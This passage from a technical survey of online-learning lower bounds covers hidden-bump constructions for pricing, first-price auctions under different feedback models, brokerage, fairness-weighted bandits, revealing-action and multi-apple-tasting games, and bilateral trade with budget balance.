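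In the cell from 0.80 to 0.81, for example, the baseline price of 0.80 sells with probability 0.3125. After the change, 0.81 sells with the same probability, so it earns 0.2531 instead of 0.25. Sale probabilities outside the cell don't change. The bump can't be higher, because a buyer who accepts 0.81 also accepts 0.80, so 0.81 can't sell more often than 0.80. In general, a cell of width $h$ allows a bump of height between $h/4$ and $h/2$, and the balance from the previous table gives $T^{2/3}$.

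A seller with only $N$ permitted prices has at most $N$ arms. Zuo proves a lower bound of order $\min\{\sqrt{NT},\,T^{2/3}\}$ for learners that observe one action per round and see the rising and falling parts of its loss, as a seller does. Each additional price makes the problem harder until there are about $T^{1/3}$ of them. Beyond that, neighbouring prices are so close that the seller can ignore most of them.

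### First-price auctions with unknown values

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Online advertising has largely moved to this format, and an advertiser often finds out what an ad slot was worth only after winning it, from clicks and purchases. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023) study such a bidder in *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations*. In each round, the bidder bids $b$ without knowing the item's value to them, $V$, or the highest competing bid, $M$. The bidder earns $V-b$ if $b\ge M$ and nothing otherwise.

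The platform decides how much the bidder sees afterwards:

- Full feedback always shows $V$ and $M$.
- Transparent feedback always shows $M$, and shows $V$ after a win.
- Semi-transparent feedback shows $V$ after a win and $M$ after a loss, as when the platform publishes only the winning bid.
- Bandit feedback shows $V$ after a win and nothing after a loss.

The environment is smooth if the joint density of $V$ and $M$ stays below a fixed limit in every round. The table gives the minimax regret, up to logarithmic factors.

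| Feedback | iid, smooth | iid, any distribution | Adversarial, smooth | Adversarial, any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Transparent | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Semi-transparent | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |
| Bandit | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |

The three lower bounds of order $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$ come from two experts, many-armed bandits and needles.

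**Linear regret.** For iid items and bandit feedback, the environment draws a number $b^*$ between 1/3 and 1/2 before play. Each item is then, with equal probability, worth 1 with a competing bid of $b^*$, or worth 0 with a competing bid slightly above $b^*$. Bidding $b^*$ wins only the valuable items, and a lower bid never wins. If $b^*=0.4$, bidding $b^*$ earns 0.3 per round on average, while a bid that beats both competing bids earns at most 0.1 because it also pays for the worthless items. After each round, the bidder sees only that it lost or, if it won, whether the item was worth 0 or 1. As with the needle price in bilateral trade, it almost certainly never finds a bid that wins only the valuable items, and its regret is at least $T/13$.

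Semi-transparent feedback removes this difficulty. A bid of 0 loses and reveals the competing bid, so after a few rounds of bidding 0 the bidder has seen both values of the competing bid and knows $b^*$.

Against an adversary, regret can be linear even with full feedback. The construction again uses a randomly shrinking interval, here starting from $[1/2, 2/3]$. In each round, a separate coin flip decides whether the item is worth 1, with the competing bid at the lower end of the interval, or worth 0, with the competing bid at the upper end. A bid inside all the intervals wins every valuable item and no worthless one, which earns at least 1/6 per round on average. No bidder can expect more than 1/8 per round, so the regret is at least $T/24$. The competing bids have to be exact, but the values could be spread evenly between 3/4 and 1 for good items and between 0 and 1/4 for bad ones.

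**Two experts.** The $\sqrt T$ bound uses a baseline in which two bids are equally good. Half of the items are cheap, with $V$ and $M$ both uniform between 0 and 1/4. The other half are valuable, with $V$ between 3/4 and 1 and $M$ between 1/4 and 1/2. A bid of 1/16 wins a quarter of the cheap items and earns 1/128 per round on average. A bid of 7/16 wins three quarters of the valuable items but overpays for every cheap one, and its average net earnings are also 1/128 per round. Making cheap items slightly more common favours the low bid, and making them slightly less common favours the high bid. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain regret of at least $\sqrt T/2048$, even with full feedback.

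The proof of the $T^{2/3}$ bound hides a cell of bids. In the baseline, $V$ is uniform between 7/8 and 1, and a bid $b$ between 1/4 and 3/4 wins an item of value $v$ with probability $1/(8(v-b))$. The profit on a win is $v-b$, so every such bid earns 1/8 on average, much as every price did in the pricing example.

To plant a bump at a bid $w$, the construction changes how values are paired with competing bids in a narrow cell around $w$. Items worth more than 15/16 face competing bids just below $w$ slightly more often, and less valuable items face competing bids just above $w$ slightly more often. The overall distributions of $V$ and of $M$ stay the same. A bidder who bids above the cell wins every item whose competing bid is in the cell and sees only the values, while one who bids below it loses all of these items and sees only the competing bids. Neither can detect the change, so a bidder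 has to bid inside the cell to find the bump. Under transparent feedback, a bid above the cell would show each value together with its competing bid, which reveals the new pairing and explains the faster rate.

For a cell of half-width $\varepsilon$, the bump is $\varepsilon/144$ high. With $K$ cells, $\varepsilon=1/(4K)$, and the problem is at least as hard as a bandit in which the raised arm gives a reward with probability $1/2+1/(6K)$ and all rewards are scaled down by a factor of 96. The proof must also simulate, from a single coin toss, everything a bidder in the cell would see. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the general criterion that a biased coin, together with independent randomness, can reproduce the feedback in two environments if and only if no signal is stronger evidence for either environment than a coin toss can be.

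Choosing $K$ of order $T^{1/3}$ gives a lower bound on regret of $0.0003\,T^{2/3}$, which is 3 over a million rounds. The general $K$-armed formula above, with 59 cells, raises this bound to about 17. The upper bound for semi-transparent feedback over the same number of rounds is more than two million.

The algorithm behind the upper bound bids 0 for the first $T^{2/3}$ rounds to collect competing bids. It then picks about $T^{1/3}$ of them as candidates, spaced so that few of the others fall between neighbours, and runs a bandit algorithm on these candidates. For a million rounds, it collects 10,000 competing bids and keeps about 100. This works for every iid distribution because the spacing depends on the data, so no large group of competing bids falls between neighbouring candidates.

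### Brokerage and the density bound

Hidden bumps can have a maximum height that depends on how concentrated the valuations are. Bolić, Cesari and Colomboni (2024), in *An Online Learning Theory of Brokerage*, study a version of bilateral trade without fixed roles. Two traders arrive each round with iid valuations, and the one with the lower valuation sells to the other if the posted price lies between them. If the valuations have a density of at most $M$, the best price is their mean, and a price at distance $\delta$ from it loses at most $M\delta^2$ per round. (Full feedback makes this easy, with regret of order $M\log T$.)

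With two-bit feedback, the upper and lower bounds are both of order $\sqrt{MT}$. The proof of the lower bound uses only two environments, although the bound has the same form as the one for a bandit with $M$ arms. In both environments, the density equals 1 over most of the range and rises to $M$ in an interval of width $1/(7M)$ around 1/2. Between 1/7 and 2/7, it tilts by $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions in the two environments, which moves the mean to $1/2+\varepsilon/196$ in one and $1/2-\varepsilon/196$ in the other.

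A broker who doesn't know the direction loses on the order of $M\varepsilon^2$ per round. Only prices between 1/7 and 2/7 reveal the direction, and each round at such a price loses at least 1/50. The broker needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of these rounds to learn the direction, so its total loss is on the order of the smaller of $M\varepsilon^2T$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. The two are equal at $\varepsilon=(MT)^{-1/4}$, where both are $\sqrt{MT}$.

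This requires both possible means to lie inside the tall part of the density, which holds only if $T$ is at least a constant times $M^3$. So $M$ can act like a number of arms only up to order $T^{1/3}$, the same limit as for cells in the continuum. Bolić and colleagues prove that, for any distribution with a density, a price at distance $\delta$ from the mean loses at most $2\delta$, whatever $M$ is. Their algorithm estimates the mean by posting evenly spaced prices and counting acceptances, and then posts that estimate in the remaining rounds. If it explores for $T^{2/3}$ rounds, its estimate is off by about $T^{-1/3}$ and its regret is about $3T^{2/3}$ for every $M$, so the lower bound can't keep growing once $M$ passes order $T^{1/3}$. For a million rounds, the regret grows with $M$ until $M$ is of order 100 and then levels off.

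If the valuation distribution need not have a density, the worst-case regret is linear. In the hard instance, each valuation is 0, $x$ or 1 with equal probability, where $x$ is close to 1/2 and the broker never posts it. The price $x$ earns about 4/9 per round and every other price between 0 and 1 about 1/3, so the regret is at least $T/9$. The advantage of $x$ does not persist if we approximate this distribution with ever taller densities. If we spread the middle valuation over a tiny interval, a price inside the interval misses half of the trades between a middle valuation and 0 or 1, so it also earns about 1/3.

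### Bids that leak information about the hidden cell

In the constructions so far, only actions inside the hidden cell reveal it. *Do Not Trust the Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies a repeated first-price auction in which bids outside the cell also reveal some information. The bidder knows the item's value and wins or loses against the real competing bid, but after a loss the platform reports the larger of that bid and an artificial one, known as a shill bid. A bidder who takes these reports at face value will overestimate the competition and tend to bid too much in later rounds.

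The bidder knows the distribution of shill bids. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the shill bid is too low to hide the real competing bid. If $\gamma$ is 0, the bidder learns only that it lost when it loses an auction, as in posted pricing. If $\gamma$ is 1, it sees the real competing bid after every loss.

The hard instance starts with an interval of bids that all earn the same, cuts it into cells of width $h$, and adds a bump of height $\varepsilon$ to one of them. The height can be at most of order $h$. Averaged over the possible positions of the bump, the KL divergence that the bidder collects over $T$ rounds is at most of order

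$$T\Big(h\varepsilon^2+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}{h}\Big).$$

The first term comes from wins and losses, which are informative only when the bid falls in the right cell, a fraction $h$ of the time. The second comes from reports with a low shill bid. A bump of height $\varepsilon$ requires the density of competing bids in the cell to change by about $\varepsilon/h$. A real competing bid lands in the cell with probability of order $h$ and then provides evidence of order $(\varepsilon/h)^2$, so each real competing bid the bidder sees provides evidence of order $\varepsilon^2/h$ on average.

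A narrower cell is harder to hit but leaks more through the reports. The two terms are equal at $h=\sqrt\gamma$. Keeping the total divergence below a constant then allows $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/2}\gamma^{-1/4}$, and since the bidder can't find the bump, its regret is of order $\varepsilon T=\sqrt T\,\gamma^{-1/4}$. When $\gamma$ is below $T^{-2/3}$, this choice would make the bump higher than its width allows. The best choice is then $h=\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, which gives the familiar $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants:

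| Chance $\gamma$ of a useful report | Cell width $h$ | Bump height $\varepsilon$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0032 | 3,200 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Even one useful report in a hundred losses cuts the regret to about a third of what it would be without any.

Foscari and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors if all the bids worth considering lie in one connected region and the shill distribution has no sharp jumps there. The algorithm maintains two estimates. The first ignores the reports and guarantees $T^{2/3}$ regret, while the second uses the reports with a correction. After bidding $p$, the algorithm computes the second estimate of the chance that a higher bid $q$ would win by counting 1 for a win and $1/F_S(q)$ for a loss with a report of at most $q$. Here $F_S(q)$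 is the probability that the shill bid is at most $q$. This estimate is right on average but very noisy if $F_S(q)$ is small.

The lower bound for several separate regions is open. The usual method of hiding a bump in each region and adding up the regrets, as in the multi-agent construction, doesn't directly apply because bids in a low region also reveal something about higher regions without extra regret.

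### When early rounds count for more

The $K$-armed bound counts how often the learner pulls the raised arm over the whole game. In some problems, it also matters when. If each round is a patient in a clinical trial, a good average result is little comfort to those treated before the trial found the better drug. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, therefore replace the average reward with a mean that gives more weight to the worst-off rounds. If $m_t$ is the expected reward in round $t$, with all arms' average rewards at least zero, the learner's score is

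$$\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t^{-q}\Big)^{-1/q}\qquad\text{for some } q>0,$$

and its regret is the best arm's mean minus this score. The regret here is per round, so the ordinary bound is $\sqrt{k/T}$ for $k$ arms instead of $\sqrt{kT}$. A larger $q$ is stricter. If a single round has an expected reward of zero, the whole score is zero.

The hard instance gives one random arm the mean $\mu$ and all the others the mean 0, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $s_t$ be the probability that the learner pulls the good arm in round $t$, averaged over the $k$ possible positions. It starts at $1/k$. The proof tracks the mutual information $I_t$ between the learner's history and the position, which measures how much the history reveals about it, and uses two facts:

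- If $s_t$ is above $1/k$, then $I_t$ is at least the KL divergence between a coin with success probability $s_t$ and one with success probability $1/k$. The learner can't beat blind guessing without information.
- In each round, $I_t$ grows by at most $\lambda s_t$, where $\lambda=\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Only pulls of the good arm produce evidence.

So a learner that rarely pulls the good arm also learns slowly where it is. Take 100 arms, a million rounds, $\sigma=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and $q=2$. Raising $s_t$ from 1% to more than 2% requires 0.0039 nats of information, and each round adds at most 0.0001 while $s_t$ is at most 2%, so $s_t$ stays at or below 2% for at least 39 rounds. These 39 rounds add at most 3.9 to the ordinary regret, which is negligible over a million rounds. Under the stricter score, each of them counts at least $50^2=2{,}500$ times as much in the sum as a round with the good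 arm, and together they lower the score by about 4.5%.

For general $k$ and $q$, the learner spends at least of order $1/\lambda$ rounds near the chance level, and each adds about $k^q$ to the sum. Choosing $\mu=\sigma\sqrt{k^q/T}$ makes the total effect a constant fraction of $\mu$. Together with the ordinary bandit bound, this gives regret of at least order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k^{\max(1,q)}}{T}} .$$

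For $q\le1$, fairness doesn't change the rate. For $q=2$, with 100 arms and a million rounds, the bound is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The information argument must be combined with the ordinary bound because it is weak for average rewards. Applied to ordinary regret, it shows only that the search takes order $(\log k)^2/\lambda$ rounds, while the counting argument for $K$ arms gives order $k/\lambda$. The information argument is strong for large $q$ because the first few rounds, which it describes well, then dominate the score.

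Sarkar and colleagues also show that standard exploration, which tries all arms equally often at the start, is too slow for this score. The previous best algorithm did this and had regret of order $\sigma\sqrt{k^{q+1}/T}$. Their algorithm puts the arms in a random order and tries the arm in position $r$ with frequency proportional to $1/r$. Once it finds an arm whose mean is certainly positive, it alternates risky pulls with pulls of that arm, which keeps the expected reward away from zero in every round. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

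## Games in which information costs reward

A bandit learner finds out about an arm by pulling it, so each test loses very little reward when all arms are nearly equally good. In other games, the actions that provide information earn much less than the best action, so every observation loses a constant amount of reward. The regret of the spam filter with a heavily penalized "don't know" answer, for example, is of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

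### The revealing-action game

In the simplest game of this kind, a coin lands heads with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in every round. The learner doesn't know the bias $\varepsilon$, which may be positive or negative. It has three actions:

- Betting on heads earns 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise.
- Betting on tails earns 1 if the coin lands tails and 0 otherwise.
- Looking earns nothing but shows how the coin landed.

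After a bet, the learner sees nothing, not even whether it won. Betting on the wrong side earns $|\varepsilon|$ less per round on average than betting on the right side, and looking earns about 1/2 less.

The learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses to find the sign of $\varepsilon$, and looking at that many adds regret of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Betting without looking adds regret of order $|\varepsilon|T$. The two are equal when $|\varepsilon|$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, where both are of order $T^{2/3}$. In prediction with two experts, the learner sees the tosses whatever it plays, so its regret is only of order $\sqrt T$.

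To prove the $T^{2/3}$ bound for every learner, we use three environments, in which the coin is fair, has bias $\varepsilon$, or has bias $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $n$ be the expected number of looks when the coin is fair.

With the fair coin, every bet earns 1/2 on average and every look earns nothing, so the regret is $n/2$.

With a biased coin, each look provides evidence of only about $\varepsilon^2/2$, measured by KL divergence from the fair coin. By Pinsker's inequality, $n$ looks change the probability of any particular bet by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt n/2$. Against the fair coin, the learner bets at most $T$ times on heads and tails together, so it can't usually be on the right side in both biased environments. Its average regret over the two is at least

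$$\frac{\varepsilon T}{2}\big(1-\varepsilon\sqrt n\big).$$

Now let $n^*=(T/4)^{2/3}$ and $\varepsilon=1/(2\sqrt{n^*})$. If $n$ is above $n^*$, the regret with the fair coin is more than $n^*/2$. Otherwise the average regret with the biased coins is at least $\varepsilon T/4$, which is also $n^*/2$. Every learner therefore has regret of at least

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac T4\Big)^{2/3}\approx 0.198\,T^{2/3}$$

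in one of the three environments. Over a million rounds this is about 1,980, and the bias that forces it is only 0.008.

The argument also works with other costs. If a look loses $c$ per round when the coin is fair, and a wrong bet loses $g\varepsilon$, the bound for large $T$ is

$$\tfrac14\,(c\,g^2)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

### The same game in bilateral trade

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues embed a revealing-action game in bilateral trade with one price and two-bit feedback. The seller's and buyer's values are independent and have bounded densities. Sellers fall into four groups, with values just above 0, 1/6, 1/4 and 2/3, and buyers fall into four groups, with values just below 1/3, 3/4, 5/6 and 1. Values in each group are uniform over an interval of width 1/48. Each group has probability 1/4, except that the lowest group of sellers has probability $(1+\varepsilon)/4$ and the next one $(1-\varepsilon)/4$.

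Three regions of prices matter:

| Region | Prices | Sellers who accept | Buyers who accept | Average gain, times 96 | Feedback depends on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1/48 to 1/6 | lowest group | all | $17+17\varepsilon$ | yes |
| $a_2$ | 13/48 to 5/16 | lowest three groups | all | $41+4\varepsilon$ | no |
| $a_3$ | 11/16 to 35/48 | all | highest three groups | $41+3\varepsilon$ | no |

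A positive $\varepsilon$ lowers some sellers' values from about 1/6 to about 0, which adds 1/6 to the gain from each of their trades. These sellers trade with every buyer at a price in $a_2$ but with only three quarters of buyers at a price in $a_3$, so the total gain rises more in $a_2$. The best price is in $a_2$ if $\varepsilon$ is positive and in $a_3$ if it is negative, with an advantage of $|\varepsilon|/96$ in both cases.

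When the broker posts a price in $a_2$ or $a_3$, sellers near 0 and sellers near 1/6 all accept, so the broker can't tell from their answers how common each group is. To separate the two groups, the broker has to post a lower price, such as one in $a_1$, which three quarters of sellers refuse. The broker loses 1/4 per round by doing this when $\varepsilon$ is 0.

The proof reaches a revealing-action game through a chain of seven games, using the Embedding and Simulation Lemmas. Most steps resemble those for full feedback, but one is new. A look at a seller is informative only half the time, because half of all sellers belong to the two upper groups. The fifth game therefore draws sellers in each round until one belongs to a lower group. After a low price, the broker sees which lower group that seller is in and how many draws it took. If the first seller was in an upper group, the broker also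 sees which one. From this it can work out the group of the first seller, the one it actually trades with. The number of draws and the choice between the upper groups don't depend on $\varepsilon$, so the Simulation Lemma removes them, leaving one toss of a biased coin per look.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state a lower bound of $\frac{11}{672}T^{2/3}$, or about 164 over a million rounds, using a 2006 result on revealing-action games. But their last game gives $a_3$ an average reward of $(41-3\varepsilon)/96$ instead of $(41+3\varepsilon)/96$, which makes the gap between the two bets seven times too large. In the corrected game, a learner that looks 530 times in a million rounds and then always bets on the side it saw more often has regret of at most about 116, so the stated constant is too large for this game.

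The rate is still correct. Every price below 1/4 loses at least $11/96$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0, and a wrong bet loses $\varepsilon/96$. With these values of $c$ and $g$, the formula above gives a bound of about $0.0058\,T^{2/3}$, which is about 58 for a million rounds.

When the seller's and buyer's values are independent and have bounded densities, a broker can guarantee regret of order $T^{2/3}$ only if the valuations are also iid across rounds. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* shows this with the densities $f$ and $g$, each spread over three squares. The adversary picks $f$ or $g$ once, then draws one of its three squares at random in each round. Within a square, the seller's and buyer's values are independent. A broker who doesn't know which squares were drawn faces the same distribution as with iid draws from $f$ or $g$, so its regret is still at least $T/24$.

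### A test that needs two prices

A broker can't tell $f$ from $g$ by posting one price, but can by posting different prices to the seller and the buyer. Suppose the broker offers the seller 1/8 and asks the buyer for 5/8. Under $f$, sellers with values below 1/8 meet buyers with values between 3/8 and 1/2, who refuse, so there is never a trade. Under $g$, the same sellers meet buyers with values between 5/8 and 3/4, so one round in three ends in a trade.

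The broker earns nothing under $f$ while it runs this test, whereas the best price earns 1/3 per round. A gap between the two prices never increases the gain from trade, so the broker's only reason to leave one is to get information.

With correlated valuations of bounded density, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave this broker an algorithm with regret of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, but proved a lower bound of only order $T^{2/3}$. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* closes the gap by raising the lower bound to order $T^{3/4}$. The proof combines tests that sacrifice reward with many candidates for the best action.

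### Tasting many apples

The reduction leads to a game called multi-apple tasting, named after the simpler problem of apple tasting. In apple tasting, the learner receives apples one at a time and can ship or taste each one. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten but uses it up. The learner incurs a loss of 1 for shipping a rotten apple or tasting a good one.

In ordinary apple tasting, the learner gives up little reward to get information. The learner is unsure whether to taste or ship only when about half of the apples are rotten, and tasting then has about the same expected loss as shipping. In feedback-graph terms, tasting reveals the losses of both actions, which is enough for regret of order $\sqrt T$.

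Multi-apple tasting has $2K$ actions. Half are exploiting actions, which give no feedback, and one unknown exploiting action earns more than the others by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. Each exploiting action is paired with an exploring action that earns a constant amount less. Playing the exploring action reveals a coin toss whose bias depends only on whether its paired exploiting action is the best one.

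To test one candidate, the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ exploring rounds, so testing all of them costs order $K/\varepsilon^2$. Never finding the good action costs order $\varepsilon T$. If $\varepsilon$ and $K$ can be chosen separately, the two costs are equal at $\varepsilon=(K/T)^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order

$$K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

For any fixed $K$, this is of order $T^{2/3}$, consistent with the classification of finite games. But the constant factor grows with $K$, and a broker choosing from a continuum of prices can face more candidates as the horizon grows.

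In bilateral trade with a bounded density, the advantage $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/K$ when there are $K$ cells, much as it is for a bump hidden in a continuum. This allows about $1/\varepsilon$ candidates instead of two, and testing them all incurs regret of order $1/\varepsilon^3$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon T$ gives $\varepsilon=T^{-1/4}$ and regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

The table shows the reward lost over a million rounds, ignoring constants. It includes a bandit with the same cells, where a test loses only $\varepsilon$.

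| Cells $K$ | Never finding the good cell, $T/K$ | Testing every cell as a bandit, $K^2$ | Testing every cell at a constant cost per test, $K^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 31,250 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A learner can test or not test, whichever loses less reward. The adversary therefore does best to use about 100 cells against a bandit learner, which forces regret of about 10,000. Against a learner that loses more reward per test, it does best to use about 32 cells, which forces regret of about 32,000.

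### Hiding the good price in the matching

Turning this into a trading problem requires valuations for which a range of prices is equally good and the informative prices are bad. The baseline distribution spreads the valuations over six squares, weighted so that posting any single price between 1/6 and 1/2 earns about 0.278 per round. In one of these squares, sellers' values lie between 1/3 and 1/2 and buyers' values lie between 2/3 and 5/6.

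The adversary picks a price $v$ between 1/3 and 1/2 and changes only how sellers and buyers are paired in this square. Sellers with values within $\varepsilon$ below $v$ are paired only with buyers whose values are above 3/4, and sellers with values within $\varepsilon$ above $v$ only with buyers whose values are below 3/4. The separate distributions of sellers' and buyers' values stay the same.

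The price $v$ is now slightly better than its neighbours. It allows trade with the sellers just below $v$, who have been paired with richer buyers, but not with the sellers just above $v$. Neither group trades at a price below the cell, and both trade at a price above it, where the two changes cancel.

To detect the change, the broker has to split both sides of the rearranged block. The seller's price must lie within $\varepsilon$ of $v$, and the buyer's price must lie between 2/3 and 5/6. If the buyer's price is lower, all the buyers in the square accept, and the broker learns only how common each seller's value is. But a buyer's price of 2/3 or more gives up the trades with buyers in other squares whose values are between 1/3 and 2/3, so each test loses at least 0.05 in reward. The broker also has to repeat the search for each of about $T^{1/4}$ possible positions of $v$.

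The 2023 proof maps each pair of prices to one of the $2K$ actions. It then generates both bits of feedback from a single coin toss, using the same criterion as the bandit bound for first-price auctions. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Analysis of Bilateral Trade with a Smoothed Adversary*, replace this reduction with a direct count. Let $N_i$ be the number of times the broker tests cell $i$, and let $M_i$ be the number of times it plays the nearly optimal prices in that cell. Write $\mathbb E^0$ for averages under the baseline and $\mathbb E^i$ for averages when the good price is in cell $i$. Then

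$$\mathbb E^i[M_i]-\mathbb E^0[M_i]\ \le\ 2\varepsilon T\sqrt{\mathbb E^0[N_i]} .$$

As in the $K$-armed bound, the learner can favour the right cell only if it has gathered evidence about that cell. Averaged over the cells, this takes a total of order $K/\varepsilon^2$ tests. In a bandit, the learner gathers evidence about an arm by playing it, but here it must use separate plays that each lose at least 1/20. A learner that makes this many tests therefore has high regret under the baseline, where there is no right cell, while one that makes fewer has high regret in most of the other environments.

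The stated bound is $10^{-6}\,T^{3/4}$, which is only about 0.03 over a million rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, and their formula also understates the bump's height by a factor of 216. With the actual height, about $\varepsilon/37$, and only five cells, their argument gives regret of more than 100 over a million rounds.

### When the broker may subsidize trades

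Under global budget balance, the broker may lose money on some trades as long as its total profit over all rounds is not negative. This weakens the broker's constraint, so the earlier lower bounds do not automatically carry over.

The six-square instance shows what can go wrong. Chen and colleagues count the broker's profit as part of the gain from trade, so the broker can make money there without reducing the gain. If it offers the seller 1/6 and asks the buyer for 1/3, it makes the same trades as with any single price in between and keeps 1/6 on each, which averages about 0.074 per round. It can spend this money in other rounds by offering the seller 1/2 and asking the buyer for 1/3. This adds trades that no single price can combine with the others, and raises the gain from 0.278 to 0.313 per round, with a subsidy of about 0.092.

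If the broker uses the profitable prices in 55% of rounds and the subsidized ones in 45%, its budget balances on average. It earns about 0.016 more per round than the best single price, or 16,000 over a million rounds. Its regret is therefore negative, even though it never looks for the hidden cell.

A hard instance for this broker must rule out such schemes. Chen and colleagues report that Bernasconi and co-authors introduced global budget balance in 2024 and proved a regret lower bound of order $T^{5/7}$ for correlated valuations. Their algorithm had regret of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, even against an oblivious adversary. Over a million rounds, these rates are about 19,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

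Chen and colleagues close this gap with a new construction that forces regret of order $T^{3/4}$ even when the valuations are iid. They first prove the bound for discrete valuations, then modify the construction to give the valuations a bounded density. The main difficulty is that the budget makes the prices a broker can afford depend on its earlier profit, so a proof can't treat the loss in each round separately.

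With independent valuations, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. Their lower-bound proof uses a variant of the four-group instance. They show that a broker who gives up gains in early rounds can't recover them all by subsidizing trades later.

### Where the exponents come from

The hard instances so far differ mainly in how many candidates the learner must test and how much reward it loses in each test. If the best candidate is better than the others by $\varepsilon$, the learner must test each one about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times to identify the best. The adversary picks $\varepsilon$ so that the learner loses about $\varepsilon T$ in reward whether it tests every candidate or gives up.

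| Problem | Candidates | Reward lost per test | Cost of testing all | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 2 | $\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Hidden cell with bandit feedback | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Revealing action | 2 | constant | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Multi-apple tasting with $1/\varepsilon$ candidates | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
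| Needle among many actions | $T$ or more | constant | order $T$ or more | $T$ |
| Two environments with the same feedback | 2 | no test exists | impossible | $T$ |

In the last two rows, $\varepsilon$ doesn't have to shrink as the horizon grows, so giving up costs a constant fraction of $T$.

Taking actions away can lower the regret in one of the two problems with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ and raise it in the other. A seller who may use only two posted prices has a bandit problem with two arms, so its regret falls to order $\sqrt T$. A broker in the four-group instance who may use only one price from $a_2$ and one from $a_3$ loses the prices in $a_1$, which are never the best choice but are its only source of information. The two remaining prices produce the same feedback for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=-1$, and their average gains differ by 1/96, so the regret is at least $T/192$.

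## Changes to the problem that restore learning

Removing some of the prices available to a broker can increase its regret, as the four-group instance shows. Adding prices, or restricting the valuations the broker can face, can make sublinear regret possible again. In bilateral trade, each such change removes one obstacle to learning but usually leaves another, which then determines the regret rate.

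### Bounded densities

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that if the joint density is at most $M$, the expected gain from trade is $4M$-Lipschitz in the price. Changing the price by $\delta$ therefore changes the expected gain by at most $4M\delta$, which rules out needles.

In their later work on smoothed adversaries, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve the constant from $4M$ to $M$ with a short argument. Suppose the broker raises its price from $x$ to $y$. It loses only the trades in which the seller's value is at most $x$ and the buyer's lies between $x$ and $y$. It wins only those in which the seller's value lies between $x$ and $y$ and the buyer's is at least $y$. In the unit square of valuations, these cases are two thin rectangles with a total area of

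$$x(y-x)+(1-y)(y-x)\ \le\ y-x .$$

Their probability is therefore at most $M(y-x)$, and each trade is worth at most 1.

The best price on a grid of $K$ prices now loses at most about $M/K$ per round compared with the best price overall. With $M=10$ and 1,000 grid prices, that is 0.01 per round. But the densities $f$ and $g$ are both bounded, and a grid doesn't help against them, so regret with one price and two-bit feedback is still linear.

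### Splitting the gain into two surpluses

The obstacle to learning from two-bit feedback is that the broker never sees the size of a gain. The decomposition lemma of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues expresses the gain through yes-or-no answers. A trade at price $p$ gives the buyer a surplus of $b-p$ and the seller a surplus of $p-s$. If $U$ is a random price, uniform between $p$ and 1, the buyer would accept it with probability $(b-p)/(1-p)$, so $1-p$ times the buyer's yes-or-no answer equals the buyer's surplus on average. The seller's surplus works the same way with a random price below $p$. In expectation,

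$$\mathbb E[\text{gain at }p]=\int_p^1\Pr[S\le p,\ B\ge\lambda]\,d\lambda+\int_0^p\Pr[S\le\lambda,\ B\ge p]\,d\lambda .$$

Each probability in these integrals involves two different prices, one for the seller and one for the buyer. A broker who posts a single price can't estimate it directly. If the valuations are independent, however, the probabilities factor:

$$\mathbb E[\text{gain at }p]=\Pr[S\le p]\,F(p)+\Pr[B\ge p]\,G(p),$$

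$$F(p)=\int_p^1\Pr[B\ge\lambda]\,d\lambda,\qquad G(p)=\int_0^p\Pr[S\le\lambda]\,d\lambda .$$

The acceptance probabilities at $p$ are local, since the broker learns them by posting $p$. $F$ and $G$ are global, because they depend on how buyers respond to higher prices and how sellers respond to lower ones. The algorithm Scouting Bandits learns the two kinds of quantity separately:

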